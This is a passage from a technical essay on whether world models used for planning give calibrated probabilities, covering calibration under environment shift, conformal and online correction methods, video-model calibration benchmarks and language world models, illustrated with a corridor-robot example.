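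The hardest requirement is to test calibration on the planner's own action sequences. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that average calibration does not prove that predictions are calibrated for the plans selected for execution. Because model predictive control executes only the first action of each plan, its log doesn't directly test the model's prediction for step 20. To test that prediction, the evaluator has to let the robot carry out some complete plans without replanning, where that is safe, or restart a simulator from the same state and run the plans there.

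Such tests require a lot of resources, so it would be useful to know when one-step tests, which require few, can replace them. Researchers could train several dozen world models in a simulator, varying the amount of data, the model's memory and how it carries uncertainty forward. Some environments would include hidden quantities that stay fixed during a run, such as load or friction. For each model, the researchers would measure one-step calibration and the variance of summed one-step errors, and use these to predict coverage at 5, 20 and 100 steps. They would then measure actual coverage, first with recorded actions and then with complete plans chosen by the planner.

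If the predictions were accurate to within a few percentage points for both recorded actions and the planner's chosen plans, engineers could rely on one-step tests that include the correlation between errors. If they were accurate only for recorded actions, the planner's choice of plans would be the main problem, and tests would have to include those plans. If they failed even for recorded actions, the likely cause would be the unfamiliar states that rollouts reach, and one-step tests would be of little use for judging calibration at any horizon beyond the one tested.

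## Can calibration be kept when the environment changes?

Suppose builders widen the corridor, and the afternoon blockage rate falls from 60% to 20%, while the morning rate stays at 20%. This is a mechanism change, because the same action at the same time of day now has different consequences. Model B was perfectly calibrated before the change, but it still forecasts 60% for the afternoon. The planner therefore takes the long way, which takes 8 minutes, when the corridor would take 6 on average.

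| | Forecasts | Brier score before | Brier score after | ECE after | Average trip after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40%, 40% | 0.240 | 0.200 | 0.20 | 6 to 8 min (tie) |
| Model B | 20%, 60% | 0.200 | 0.240 | 0.20 | 7 min |
| Model C | 5%, 90% | 0.256 | 0.416 | 0.425 | 7 min |
| Model D | 30%, 38% | 0.229 | 0.181 | 0.14 | 6 min |

D now has the best scores and leads to the best routes, but only because its afternoon forecast happened to be the lowest of the four.

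Reweighting the old log corrected A for a policy shift, but it cannot correct B. The weights depend only on the state and the action, so all 50 afternoon corridor trips get the same weight and the blockage rate among them stays at 30 in 50. Gibbs and Candès (2021) state in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* that reweighting requires the distribution of outcomes for a given input to stay constant.

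A planner tends to discover changes that make its chosen actions worse and miss changes that make its rejected actions better. With B's forecasts, the robot never enters the corridor in the afternoon, so its log will never contain the improved outcomes needed to correct the 60%. If morning blockages had risen to 60% instead, the robot would have run into them within days.

### Why inputs alone cannot reveal the change

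Unlabelled data, meaning recorded inputs without their outcomes, does not help an engineer detect the rebuild if the robot keeps the same schedule. The inputs for this robot are the time of day and the chosen route, so they would be the same in the rebuilt building as in an identical one that nobody rebuilt. Any alarm computed from them would go off equally often in both buildings, so it would detect the change no more often than it raised a false alarm.

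Real changes often leave detectable signs. For example, a camera might record fresh paint, which could trigger an alarm. But nobody can tell from the paint whether blockages have become rarer or more common without existing data connecting the two.

World models have an advantage here over most classifiers because they predict the next state, which the robot usually observes a moment later without anyone having to label it. But the robot observes outcomes only for the actions it takes.

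### Corrupted data and clean corrections

Most of the evidence on calibration in changed conditions comes from classifiers. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on clean data and tested them on data altered by increasing amounts. For photographs, they used 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. They also tested networks on digits, news articles, DNA sequences and 37 million records of online advertisements.

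"Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?" (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared a plain network with several ways of improving its uncertainty estimates. Temperature scaling adjusted the network's confidence using a single parameter fitted on clean validation data. Dropout averaged many predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off. The ensemble averaged the predictions of ten separately trained networks. Variational inference learned a distribution over each weight instead of a single value. Some versions applied dropout or variational inference only to the last layer.

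The table gives the median ECE across all altered versions of a dataset, then the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of photographs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127, 0.288 | 0.102, 0.164 | 0.097, 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049, 0.180 | 0.072, 0.129 | 0.113, 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034, 0.174 | 0.043, 0.109 | 0.085, 0.116 |
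| Ensemble | 0.037, 0.110 | 0.032, 0.053 | 0.100, 0.141 |

Accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates fell for every method tested as the alterations grew. On photographs, temperature scaling worked well for slight distortions, but its ECE rose sharply for strong ones. Ensembles were the most robust. Doubling the number of filters in a single network did not improve its calibration under medium or strong distortion, so extra parameters alone do not explain the ensembles' advantage. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

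The advertisement test is the closest of these to the rebuilt corridor. Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the recorded features with random values, so the same list of features no longer implied the same chance of a click. Distorting a photograph of a dog, by contrast, does not change the correct label. On the advertisements, temperature scaling made calibration worse than no correction. The ensemble had the best Brier score at most corruption strengths, but its median ECE was no better than the plain network's.

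An ensemble might not help with a mechanism change. Five networks trained on resamples of the robot's old log would give afternoon forecasts typically within about 7 points of 60%. They would agree closely because the old evidence is plentiful, and the small differences between them would not point to 20%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Newer image models stay calibrated much better than those of 2019 when images are distorted. Hekler and colleagues found that older designs had a higher ECE on distorted photographs than on clean ones, while current designs had a substantially lower ECE on the distorted ones. This may be partly because current designs are underconfident on clean photographs. If a network is 70% confident and right 80% of the time, distortion that cuts its accuracy to 72% without changing its confidence makes it better calibrated. The improvement is real, but an engineer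 cannot count on the drop in accuracy offsetting the underconfidence in the next environment.

Artificial distortions may also be a poor guide to natural changes. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or photographs from other places. Fine-tuned versions of large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch. Ensembles improved calibration whichever correction the researchers used, and correcting each member before averaging worked better than correcting the average.

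For single models, adding a few unrelated images (pictures of textures) to the data used to fit the correction helped most. Methods designed for changed conditions were not necessarily better than simple ones. Improving calibration under changed conditions often made it worse on ordinary data, so an engineer has to judge how likely a change is before choosing a correction.

Corrections fitted on clean data can still fail when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that interpret satellite images. Under fairly heavy simulated cloud, temperature scaling fitted on clear images barely changed one model's ECE, from 0.400 to 0.403. Ensembles helped but left large errors. An output layer based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud, at similar accuracy. Under the heaviest cloud, temperature scaling improved the log score but raised the ECE, so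 evaluators who each reported only one of these measures could reach opposite conclusions.

Pretraining on varied data can make a model more robust to changes in how things look. Some of the shifts that Roschewitz and colleagues studied also changed how common each class was, which can alter the right probability for the same image. But pretraining cannot supply the new blockage rate in a particular building, so a planner needs a way to respond to such changes after training.

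### Falling back when inputs are unfamiliar

One response is to detect inputs unlike the training data and stop relying on the model for them. When an out-of-distribution score, such as LUCID's or the disagreement within an ensemble, exceeds its threshold, the system switches to a fallback. A robot might slow down, ask a person or take a route with a known travel time.

This works only if the uncertainty score is high where the model is wrong. Ovadia and colleagues showed networks trained on digits a completely different set of images, and most methods still gave confident answers. In a harder test, they trained networks on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix that included sequences from 60 unknown classes. Even with the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were right.

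False alarms add up over a plan. If the threshold flags 1% of ordinary states and the flags are independent, 18% of ordinary 20-step plans contain at least one. When unfamiliar states are rare, most alarms can be false. If one state in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the detector catches 95% of those at the same threshold, only about 9% of its alarms are real. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the fallback takes only a few minutes, but a car that brakes hard on a motorway at each one creates a new danger.

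In the rebuilt corridor, the detector does nothing. An ordinary afternoon is one of the most familiar inputs in the log.

### Widening the sets for a bounded shift

An engineer who can limit how far the environment will change can build prediction sets that allow for any change within the limit. This is robust conformal prediction. One version, by Aolaritei and colleagues, uses two numbers. A share $\rho$ of cases may change arbitrarily, and in the rest the prediction error may change by at most $\varepsilon$. With many calibration cases, the radius for a miss probability of $\delta$ is approximately

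$$\text{radius} = Q(1-\delta+\rho) + \varepsilon,$$

where $Q$ gives the quantile of the old errors at that level. If a 90% set for a pedestrian's position has a radius of 0.8 metres and no error can grow by more than 0.2 metres, a radius of 1 metre is enough.

The allowance $\rho$ widens intervals much more. For normally distributed errors, a 90% interval extends 1.64 standard deviations either side of the prediction. It has to extend 1.96 if 5% of cases may change arbitrarily, and 2.58 if 9% may. At 10%, no bounded interval is guaranteed to work, because all the changed cases could fall outside it. The rebuild changed the afternoon blockage rate by 40 percentage points, which is far above that limit, so a 90% set that allowed for the change could not rule anything out.

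Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, try to keep the allowance small by first adapting to the change. They assume that an observable quantity, such as traffic density, indicates how the environment has changed. Their planner works as follows:

1. Before deployment, train a generative model on prediction errors from several environments, so that it can produce typical errors for a given value of the observable quantity.
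2. During deployment, measure that quantity and generate 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors for it.
3. Compute the conformal radius from the synthetic errors and widen it by an allowance for the difference between synthetic and real errors.
4. Plan a path that stays safe for every position in the resulting sets, execute the first action and repeat.

If the difference is within the allowance and the planner can find a safe path at every step, the robot stays safe for the whole run with the chosen probability.

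Rahaman and colleagues tested the planner with a simulated car and two moving obstacles in ten environments, each with different destinations for the obstacles. The observable quantity was the obstacles' average sideways speed over a short initial period. When the car followed one plan without replanning, a planner calibrated on a single environment often violated the safety limit, and one that used synthetic errors without widening also had violations. The two versions with widened sets met the 90% coverage target in all ten environments and almost never violated the safety limit. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even for planners whose coverage had fallen, so a lack of collisions in a test with replanning is weak evidence of coverage.

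The main difficulty is determining how large the allowance should be. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that this requires prior knowledge. They estimate it from data collected in the test environment or, if there is none, from data on the most similar environments they have seen. Four of the five environments they held out of the generative model's training data lay between environments they had used, so this kind of estimate looks better than it would for an unprecedented change. Planning took under half a second per step, but the simulation's steps were an eighth of a second apart.

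The approach seems to suit changes that recur and have a measurable cause, such as traffic or fog. The corridor robot could use it if the number of pallets waiting outside predicted blockages, but not for a rebuild that nobody had recorded before.

### Correcting the sets online

Adaptive conformal inference, the method of Gibbs and Candès, needs no limit on the change. It adjusts the sets after every outcome. At step $t$ the method builds a set with a nominal miss rate $\alpha_t$, then checks whether the outcome fell outside it. If so, $\mathrm{error}_t = 1$, and otherwise it is 0. The update is

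$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{error}_t),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target miss rate and $\gamma$ is the step size. With a 10% target and $\gamma = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045, which widens the next set. A hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits offset one miss.

The proof of the guarantee is short. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set contains every outcome, so the next step cannot be a miss and $\alpha_t$ rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next step must be a miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore always stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

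$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{error}_t - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{T\gamma},
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{error}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.05$ and 1,000 steps, the bound is $0.95/50$, or 1.9 percentage points. It holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. The equation on the left gives a tighter limit on excess misses, because $\alpha_{T+1}$ cannot be lower than −0.05. The 1,000 steps therefore contain between 81 and 103 misses.

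Gibbs and Candès used a smaller step size of 0.005 in their experiments, which makes the same bound 18 points after 1,000 steps. A larger step size adapts faster but makes the sets fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 stocks and compared their method with ordinary conformal sets. For both methods, they refitted the forecasting model on the latest 1,250 trading days. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the ordinary sets failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while coverage with the adaptive ones stayed close to 90%, so refitting alone was not always enough to maintain coverage.

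Gibbs and Candès also predicted county vote totals in the 2020 US election, with the counties ordered by time zone from east to west. Coverage of the ordinary sets dropped when the results moved to a new time zone, while the adaptive sets again stayed near the target. The error score also mattered. Coverage swung much more widely when they stopped dividing the stock errors by the predicted volatility.

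### Misses come before the correction

Suppose a gripper's stopping errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1 cm, which doubles when its rubber pads wear out. The old 90% interval, 1.64 cm either side, now contains only 59% of outcomes. The new 90% interval extends 3.29 cm either side, which would have contained 99.9% of the old errors. If the method still uses the old errors as its reference, $\alpha_t$ has to fall from 0.1 to 0.001 to restore 90% coverage.

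Only misses can lower $\alpha_t$. By the equation above, the number of misses above the 10% target equals the fall in $\alpha_t$ divided by $\gamma$, which is about 20 with $\gamma = 0.005$ and about 2 with $\gamma = 0.05$. With the larger step size, however, one miss at $\alpha_t = 0.001$ takes it to −0.044, so the next nine sets contain every possible outcome and are useless for planning.

An easy period can make a later change more harmful. If the environment becomes more predictable, $\alpha_t$ rises and the sets shrink. When the environment becomes less predictable again, it takes more misses to bring $\alpha_t$ down far enough. The limit of 103 misses in 1,000 steps is for a run that starts with $\alpha_t$ at 0.1, so it may not hold for 1,000 steps taken from the middle of a run.

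*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes average coverage over a data stream as a weaker guarantee than the usual one. Someone could achieve 90% coverage without any model by predicting the set of all outcomes nine times out of ten and the empty set the tenth time. Rahaman and colleagues object that an average over time does not ensure safety at each point. This objection seems decisive for collisions, since 900 safe steps do not compensate for 100 accidents. For travel times or stock orders, where losses add up and offset each other, a long-run average is much closer to what the planner needs.

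The method also requires the outcome after every step, a limit that Gibbs and Candès acknowledge. The robot can observe the outcome of a forecast 20 steps ahead only after 20 steps, and only if it follows the plan that far. It observes no outcomes for the rebuilt corridor in the afternoon.

### Calibration on any sequence

Online correction can achieve calibrated probabilities as well as coverage. As described earlier, an adversary can defeat any deterministic forecasting rule. But Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomizes can bring the stated probabilities arbitrarily close to the observed frequencies on any sequence.

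Randomizing helps because the adversary can no longer base blockages on which forecast the robot gives. Suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose between forecasts of 49% and 51%, and the adversary must decide before the toss whether to block the corridor. If the adversary blocks it every day, both forecasts turn out too low and the robot moves to higher ones. To keep the robot near 50%, the adversary has to block about half the trips, and then both forecasts are nearly right.

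Calibration in a changing environment takes time to reach. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) shows that the calibration error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of forecasts, and that this rate cannot be improved in general. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many forecasts. If the forecaster may give two nearby probabilities instead of one, and the evaluator counts whichever is closer to the outcome, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ without randomization.

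These forecasters can be calibrated without knowing anything about what they predict, so long-run calibration cannot be evidence of such knowledge. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2023) therefore recommend testing expertise with the Brier score, which penalizes uninformative forecasts such as model A's even when they are calibrated. They also give an online procedure that makes any forecaster's probabilities calibrated without losing the information in them.

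A changing environment makes this weakness worse. A constant forecast of 40% is perfectly calibrated over 100 afternoons, 50 before the rebuild and 50 after it, yet it is 20 points off the true rate every afternoon. The planner needs the current rate, which an average over both periods does not provide.

### Noticing a change in time

Whether an agent can notice a change in time depends on how quickly outcomes accumulate and how much harm they do. Suppose the corridor robot considers only two afternoon blockage rates possible, 60% and 20%. Each clear trip doubles the odds in favour of 20%, and each blocked trip cuts them to a third. If the rate really has fallen to 20%, moving from even odds to 100 to 1 takes about 15 trips on average. A robot that tries the corridor on one afternoon in ten would need about 150 days. More frequent trials would reveal the change sooner, but each one adds 2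 minutes on average if nothing has changed.

Changes in the rate of a rare danger are harder to detect. Suppose the collision rate for a manoeuvre rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Each collision multiplies the odds that the rate has risen by ten, while each safe manoeuvre lowers them slightly, so going from even odds to 100 to 1 takes at least three collisions. An agent that learns only from collisions therefore cannot detect the change in time to avoid them.

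The experiments above do not measure this delay directly. Gibbs and Candès averaged coverage over 500 trading days, so even 20 extra misses in a row would have lowered it by only 4 percentage points. Rahaman and colleagues specified which quantity their planner should monitor.

A convincing test would change a simulator's dynamics at random times without telling the agent. Some changes would be visible in the camera images, some would not, and some would affect only actions the agent currently avoids. Other runs would contain no change, to measure false alarms. The agent would choose its own actions, and the researchers would set the acceptable losses in advance. They would record the harm done between each change and the agent's response, the coverage over the first 20 steps after the change, and the losses from any exploratory trials. Comparing these results with those of a second agent,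 told of each change as it happened, would show how much of the loss came from noticing late.

If the agent responded in time only to visible changes, its success would depend on the environment's appearance, and it could fail after a rebuild like the corridor's. If it also kept losses acceptable after invisible changes, including improvements to routes it had abandoned, that would be good evidence that it learns from outcomes quickly enough. For rare collisions, the researchers would have to show that the agent responds before the first collision to signs such as longer braking distances or smaller gaps to obstacles.

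## Do video and language world models give outcomes their true frequencies?

A video model's forecast is how often each outcome occurs across many videos generated from the same starting image and instructions, with only the random seed changed, because the model doesn't output a probability for each outcome. The model is calibrated if those frequencies match the real ones.

A single video can't reveal miscalibration. Suppose a model always shows a clear corridor in the morning and a blocked one in the afternoon. Each video is plausible, but the model's forecasts of a blockage are 0% and 100%. Their Brier score is 0.30, worse than that of any of the four corridor models.

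Counting outcomes also adds noise. If a planner generates eight videos per forecast with a perfectly calibrated model, it will choose the wrong route on about 6% of mornings and 17% of afternoons because too many or too few of the eight show a blockage. The expected Brier score rises from 0.200 to 0.225, almost as high as model D's. The problem is worse for rare events. If a manoeuvre ends in a collision once in 1,000 times, a set of 32 videos will contain no collision 97% of the time, and the planner will treat the risk as zero.

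### Six video models and nine games of chance

*CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six video models on nine scenes with known odds. In two scenes, a ball falls through ten rows of pegs into one of 11 bins, with a 24.6% chance of reaching the middle one. Three scenes have two equally likely outcomes, left or right: a ball at a fork, a person at a T-junction, and a swinging double pendulum. The other four show a die, a playing card (only the suit counts), a lottery with 20 balls, and a roulette wheel (18/37 each for red and black, 1/37 for green).

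The models were Google's Veo 3.1, Nvidia's Cosmos3-Super, ByteDance's SeeDance-2.0, Runway's Gen-4.5, and Alibaba's HappyHorse-1.0 and WAN-2.7. Each generated 32 videos per scene. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that interprets images and video, classified each video's outcome three times, and the majority answer counted. A video had no readable outcome if, for example, the ball vanished or split in two.

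Sadeghi and colleagues measured miscalibration by the total variation distance between the observed shares $\hat p_i$ and the true probabilities $p_i$:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac12\sum_i |\hat p_i - p_i|.$$

The distance is the share of probability assigned to the wrong outcomes. It is 5/6, or 0.83, for a model that always shows the same face of a die. With 32 videos, chance alone would give even a perfect model an average distance of 0.07 on a left-or-right scene, 0.16 on the die and 0.32 on the lottery, so the figures below are comparable within a row but not between rows.

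They also ran a chi-squared test for each pair of model and scene, correcting for the number of tests. Bold figures mark the pairs where the test rejects calibration. A dash means only one video had a readable outcome. The table omits the pendulum because no model produced more than three usable videos of it.

| Scene | WAN | SeeDance | HappyHorse | Veo | Runway | Cosmos3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
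| Peg board, realistic | **0.71** | 0.27 | **0.58** | – | 0.37 | **0.50** |
| Peg board, animated | **0.75** | **0.66** | **0.68** | 0.49 | **0.20** | – |
| Ball at a fork | **0.25** | 0.19 | 0.00 | **0.24** | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Person at a junction | **0.21** | 0.19 | 0.12 | **0.50** | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Die | **0.68** | **0.42** | **0.80** | **0.83** | **0.40** | **0.28** |
| Card suit | **0.58** | **0.50** | **0.50** | **0.50** | – | – |
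| Lottery | **0.69** | 0.40 | **0.95** | **0.90** | **0.50** | 0.70 |
| Roulette colour | **0.26** | **0.12** | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.12 | **0.47** |

The test rejects calibration for 28 of the 44 pairs with enough readable videos. Most of the models put too much probability on a few outcomes. Veo 3.1 showed the same face of the die in all 32 videos and turned the person the same way every time. HappyHorse drew the same lottery ball in all 25 of its readable videos. No model does best on every test case. For example, Cosmos3-Super has the smallest distance on the die but the largest on roulette.

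The models can also produce rare outcomes too often. Green should come up in 2.7% of roulette spins, but it appeared in about 14% of readable videos from WAN and Runway and 15% of those from SeeDance. If a model inflated the frequency of a rare danger this much, a planner using it would greatly overestimate the risk.

The chi-squared test and the distance measure can disagree. On the animated peg board, Runway fails the test with a distance of 0.20, while Veo passes with a distance of 0.49. The chi-squared statistic divides the squared difference between observed and expected counts by the expected count, so it is very sensitive to rare outcomes. The leftmost bin has a probability of 1/1,024, and in a set of 32 videos, a single ball there adds about 30 to a statistic that averages 10 for a perfect model.

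### The starting image and the guidance setting

The starting image seems to explain part of the bias. It shows the die's one and five, and the die in the generated videos tended to land on these faces. Sadeghi and colleagues also tested prompts that requested a particular face, generating five videos per face. When the prompt requested a two, SeeDance produced it in three of five videos, compared with only 3% of videos when the prompt left the result open. SeeDance can therefore generate a two, but does so too rarely with open prompts. HappyHorse produced the requested face no more often than chance, so it may be unable to generate some faces at all.

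A second cause is classifier-free guidance, a setting that makes the video follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety. The researchers could change it only in Cosmos3-Super. On the die, the distance was 0.31 at the default setting of 6 and 0.51 at 9. At 1.0 and 1.5 it fell to 0.17, about what a perfect model would score with so few readable videos. The share of readable videos also fell, from 97% at the default to 66% at 1.0 and 78% at 1.5.

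An engineer who adjusts guidance to get clearer pictures may therefore change the model's probabilities without noticing. Sadeghi and colleagues write that lower guidance can close the calibration gap entirely. That claim is too strong for results from 21 and 25 readable videos, because their test can detect miscalibration but can't show that a model is calibrated.

### How much the benchmark can show

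With 32 videos, the test reliably detects only large faults. It has an 80% chance of rejecting a model when the true distance is about 0.12 on roulette, 0.24 on a left-or-right scene and 0.49 on a peg board. A model that turned the person left 74% of the time would still pass about one test in five. Passing is therefore not evidence that the 16 pairs that did so are calibrated. Cosmos3-Super passed on the lottery with a distance of 0.70, but only seven of its videos were readable. Seven videos can show at most seven of the 20 balls, so even a perfect model would have had a distance of at least 0.65.

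The distance ignores unreadable videos, whereas the benchmark's overall score counts them as complete failures. That score is close to 0 for a perfect model and ranges from 0.39 for SeeDance to 0.65 for Veo. When Sadeghi and colleagues assumed that the missing outcomes would have brought each model as close as possible to the true odds, Runway's score fell from 0.48 to 0.08, which is still above the 0.04 that a perfect model would rarely exceed by chance. The missing outcomes could therefore change the ranking of the models, but not the finding that all six are miscalibrated.

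Gemini's readings agreed with a person's on 152 of 162 videos (93.8%) and on 15 of 18 card videos. Errors at this rate could change a borderline result but could not produce the most extreme ones. The models' different video lengths don't explain the results either, since regenerating videos at five seconds each changed the overall scores by at most 0.05.

Sadeghi and colleagues work at Odyssey, a company that builds world models. All six models they tested come from other companies. The team has released its code, prompts and starting images, so others can check the results.

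For planning, the test's main limit is that each scene has one starting image and no choice of action. A model could pass the test by learning that dice are fair, just as model A is calibrated without distinguishing mornings from afternoons. A planner needs frequencies that change correctly when the action changes. The known odds are also partly assumed. The 50% for the person at the junction assumes that a symmetrical picture means even odds, but real people might favour one side. Still, a model that always shows the person turning the same way is a poor basis for estimating where a pedestrian will go.

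### A network that predicts the video's errors

Another approach is to keep the video model as it is and train a second network to estimate when it will be wrong. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that predict video from a robot's actions. Its method, C3, adds a small probe network whose input is the video model's internal features. For each small part of the compressed video, the probe estimates the probability that the prediction error is below a chosen threshold. The training loss is the Brier score or cross-entropy, which is the log score averaged over cases. Both are strictly proper, so the best possible probe gives the true probability that the error is below the threshold.

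This probability measures something different from what CaliBench tests. Suppose one video model shows every face of a fair die equally often and another always shows a one. Either model's generated throw matches the real throw a sixth of the time, so a perfectly calibrated probe would give both a confidence of 17%, even though only the first model has the right frequencies.

In the corridor, which has only two outcomes, a planner could still use the probe. If the video shows a clear corridor and the confidence in that part of the image is 80%, the chance of a blockage is 20%. With more than two outcomes, the confidence doesn't show which other outcome would happen instead. A 60% confidence that the cup stays in the gripper doesn't indicate whether it would otherwise land on the table or the floor.

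Mei and colleagues built three versions of the C3 probe, one with a fixed error threshold, one with an adjustable threshold and one that sorts errors into several classes. They tested C3 on two collections of robot recordings, with 110 test trajectories from Bridge and 83 from DROID. On Bridge, all three versions had low average errors, and they tended to be underconfident when the threshold was strict. On DROID, the expected calibration error was 0.073 and the largest gap in any bin was 0.174.

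The confidence separated good predictions from bad ones only weakly. On Bridge, its correlation with the size of the error was −0.373 for the fixed threshold and −0.172 for the adjustable one, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. On DROID it was −0.149. For the version with several classes, higher confidence went with larger errors until the researchers limited the analysis to the classes for small errors, where the correlation was −0.130. A probe can have a low ECE despite weak correlations, because one that gives every part of the video the average success rate is also calibrated.

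Mei and colleagues tested a method that needs less training than C3 and ranks errors about as well. They generated several videos from the same input and measured how much the videos varied. This variation had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, against −0.36 for C3 in the same comparison. The signs differ because variation measures uncertainty and C3 measures confidence. However, a planner using variation would have to generate several videos for every prediction, whereas C3's probe needs only one.

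The researchers also recorded 50 trajectories in unfamiliar conditions, ten each with new backgrounds, lighting, clutter, target objects and gripper attachments. The main text presents these results as heat maps, which mark invented or distorted objects as uncertain. An appendix adds a reliability diagram and reports only a very small loss of calibration. It also gives an ECE of 0.0998 and a largest gap of 0.171, but refers to an earlier section that doesn't contain these figures, so it is unclear whether they describe the unfamiliar conditions or the ordinary ones. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that their theoretical guarantee covers only the training distribution.

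Like guidance, the method of generating video affects calibration. When the researchers used diffusion forcing while producing the confidence maps, the ECE rose to about 0.33. An engineer who changes how the model generates video should measure calibration again.

### When "calibration" means a ranking

The same group earlier used "calibration" in a different sense when presenting S-QUBED, a method for estimating the uncertainty of a text-to-video model (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025, *How Confident are Video Models?*). For each prompt, a language model wrote ten more specific versions, and the video model generated ten videos from each. S-QUBED treats the spread among the specific prompts as aleatoric uncertainty and the spread among videos from the same specific prompt as epistemic uncertainty.

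The paper tests calibration by computing the rank correlation between this uncertainty and the similarity of the generated videos to a real one. The correlation was negative, as it should be, on both collections of videos, but it was statistically significant at the 99% level on one and only at the 89.9% level on the other. Like other rank-based tests, this one doesn't check whether the uncertainties are the right size.

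Mei and colleagues reject ECE for this purpose because it requires discrete right answers. That objection seems weaker now that CaliBench sorts videos into discrete outcomes and C3 turns an error into a yes-or-no event. Another weakness is that the way they chose their similarity measure favours a positive finding. They compared four measures on ten prompts that they had ranked by vagueness, and chose the one that correlated best with that ranking. Their main test was then whether this measure correlates with estimated uncertainty.

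The split between the two kinds of uncertainty also handles physical chance poorly. If the prompt describes a die throw completely, any variation among the videos counts as lack of knowledge. A model that correctly shows all six faces would therefore get a higher estimate for lack of knowledge than one that always shows the same face.

### Language models that predict the results of actions

Unlike most video models, a language world model assigns a probability to every token it generates. But many different texts can describe the same event, so the probability of one text is not the probability of the event.

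Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, use these token probabilities to decide when an agent should see a prediction. Their system, WorldEvolver, adds past transitions and rules learned from earlier mistakes to the language model's prompt. It computes a confidence for each prediction,

$$q = \Bigl(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\Bigr)^{1/n},$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the $i$th of $n$ tokens. The agent sees the prediction only if $q$ reaches a threshold.

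This average corrects for length, so long texts don't automatically get a low confidence, but it also understates the uncertainty in the words that matter. Suppose a model correctly gives an afternoon blockage a probability of 60%, and only the word "blocked" is in doubt. If the whole prediction has five tokens, the confidence is $0.6^{1/5}$, or 90%. If it has 20, the confidence is 97%. A planner that treated either figure as the chance of a blockage would overestimate it by at least 30 percentage points.

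Filtering predictions only requires confidence to be higher when the model is more accurate. Zhang and colleagues assume that it is, and note that the relationship can vary between environments and models. In two text-based environments, household tasks and science experiments, the filter raised the agents' success rate by 1.1 to 7.5 percentage points across all eight combinations of environment, agent type and language model. The smallest gains correspond to a single task out of 90, so they may be due to chance. Agents with the filter did better than agents without a world model in six of the eight combinations.

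Better predictions had little effect on task success. When the researchers cleared the system's memory before each trajectory, the share of predictions that were exactly right in the science environment fell from 51.6% to 20.7%. In a separate planning test, clearing the memory before each task lowered the success rate by only about one percentage point. Part of the reason is that the system still kept its memory across five attempts at the same task, and an agent can often adjust its actions after seeing the real result.

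Song and Cai (2026), in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, count how often a language agent's imagined next state is wrong. This error rate is useful where actions have fixed results. But in the corridor, an agent that knew the odds exactly and always imagined the most likely outcome would still be wrong on 20% of mornings, so the error rate alone can't show whether errors come from chance or from a bad model.

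*PlanU* (Deng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) separates randomness in the environment from randomness in the language model's answers, which can describe the same state in several ways, and criticizes planners that ignore randomness in the environment. An earlier planner, RAP, asks the language model several times what will happen and then plans as if the most frequent answer were certain.

An example from their tests shows how this leads to worse choices. One stock always earns 0.9, while another earns 1 with 60% probability and otherwise nothing. A planner that keeps only the most frequent outcome predicts a profit of 1 for the second stock and buys it. Its average profit is then 0.6 instead of 0.9, even if the language model's answers have exactly the right frequencies.

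PlanU instead stores a range of possible returns for each action. The language model's token probabilities only set the starting values. During the search, PlanU tries actions in the environment and updates the range with the results, so it doesn't need accurate probabilities from the language model. This works in a game or a simulator that the planner can restart, but a robot can't risk a collision to find out how likely it is.

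WorldEvolver's filter and PlanU's search don't require a language model's probabilities to match real frequencies, so success with either method is not evidence that the probabilities match. Turtel and colleagues compared a language model's stated probabilities with outcomes, but for news events that don't depend on an action. A direct test for planning would fix a state and an action, sample the model's prediction many times, group the predictions by the event they describe, and compare the counts with results from the real environment.

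### Will larger models become calibrated by themselves?

Language models learn by minimizing the log score, a strictly proper scoring rule, on the next token, so with enough data and capacity their probabilities should approach the frequencies in the training data. Those frequencies may differ from the ones in the world. People are more likely to write about a jackpot than an ordinary spin, so a model that reproduces their writing perfectly will predict jackpots too often. Later training and settings such as guidance can shift the frequencies further.

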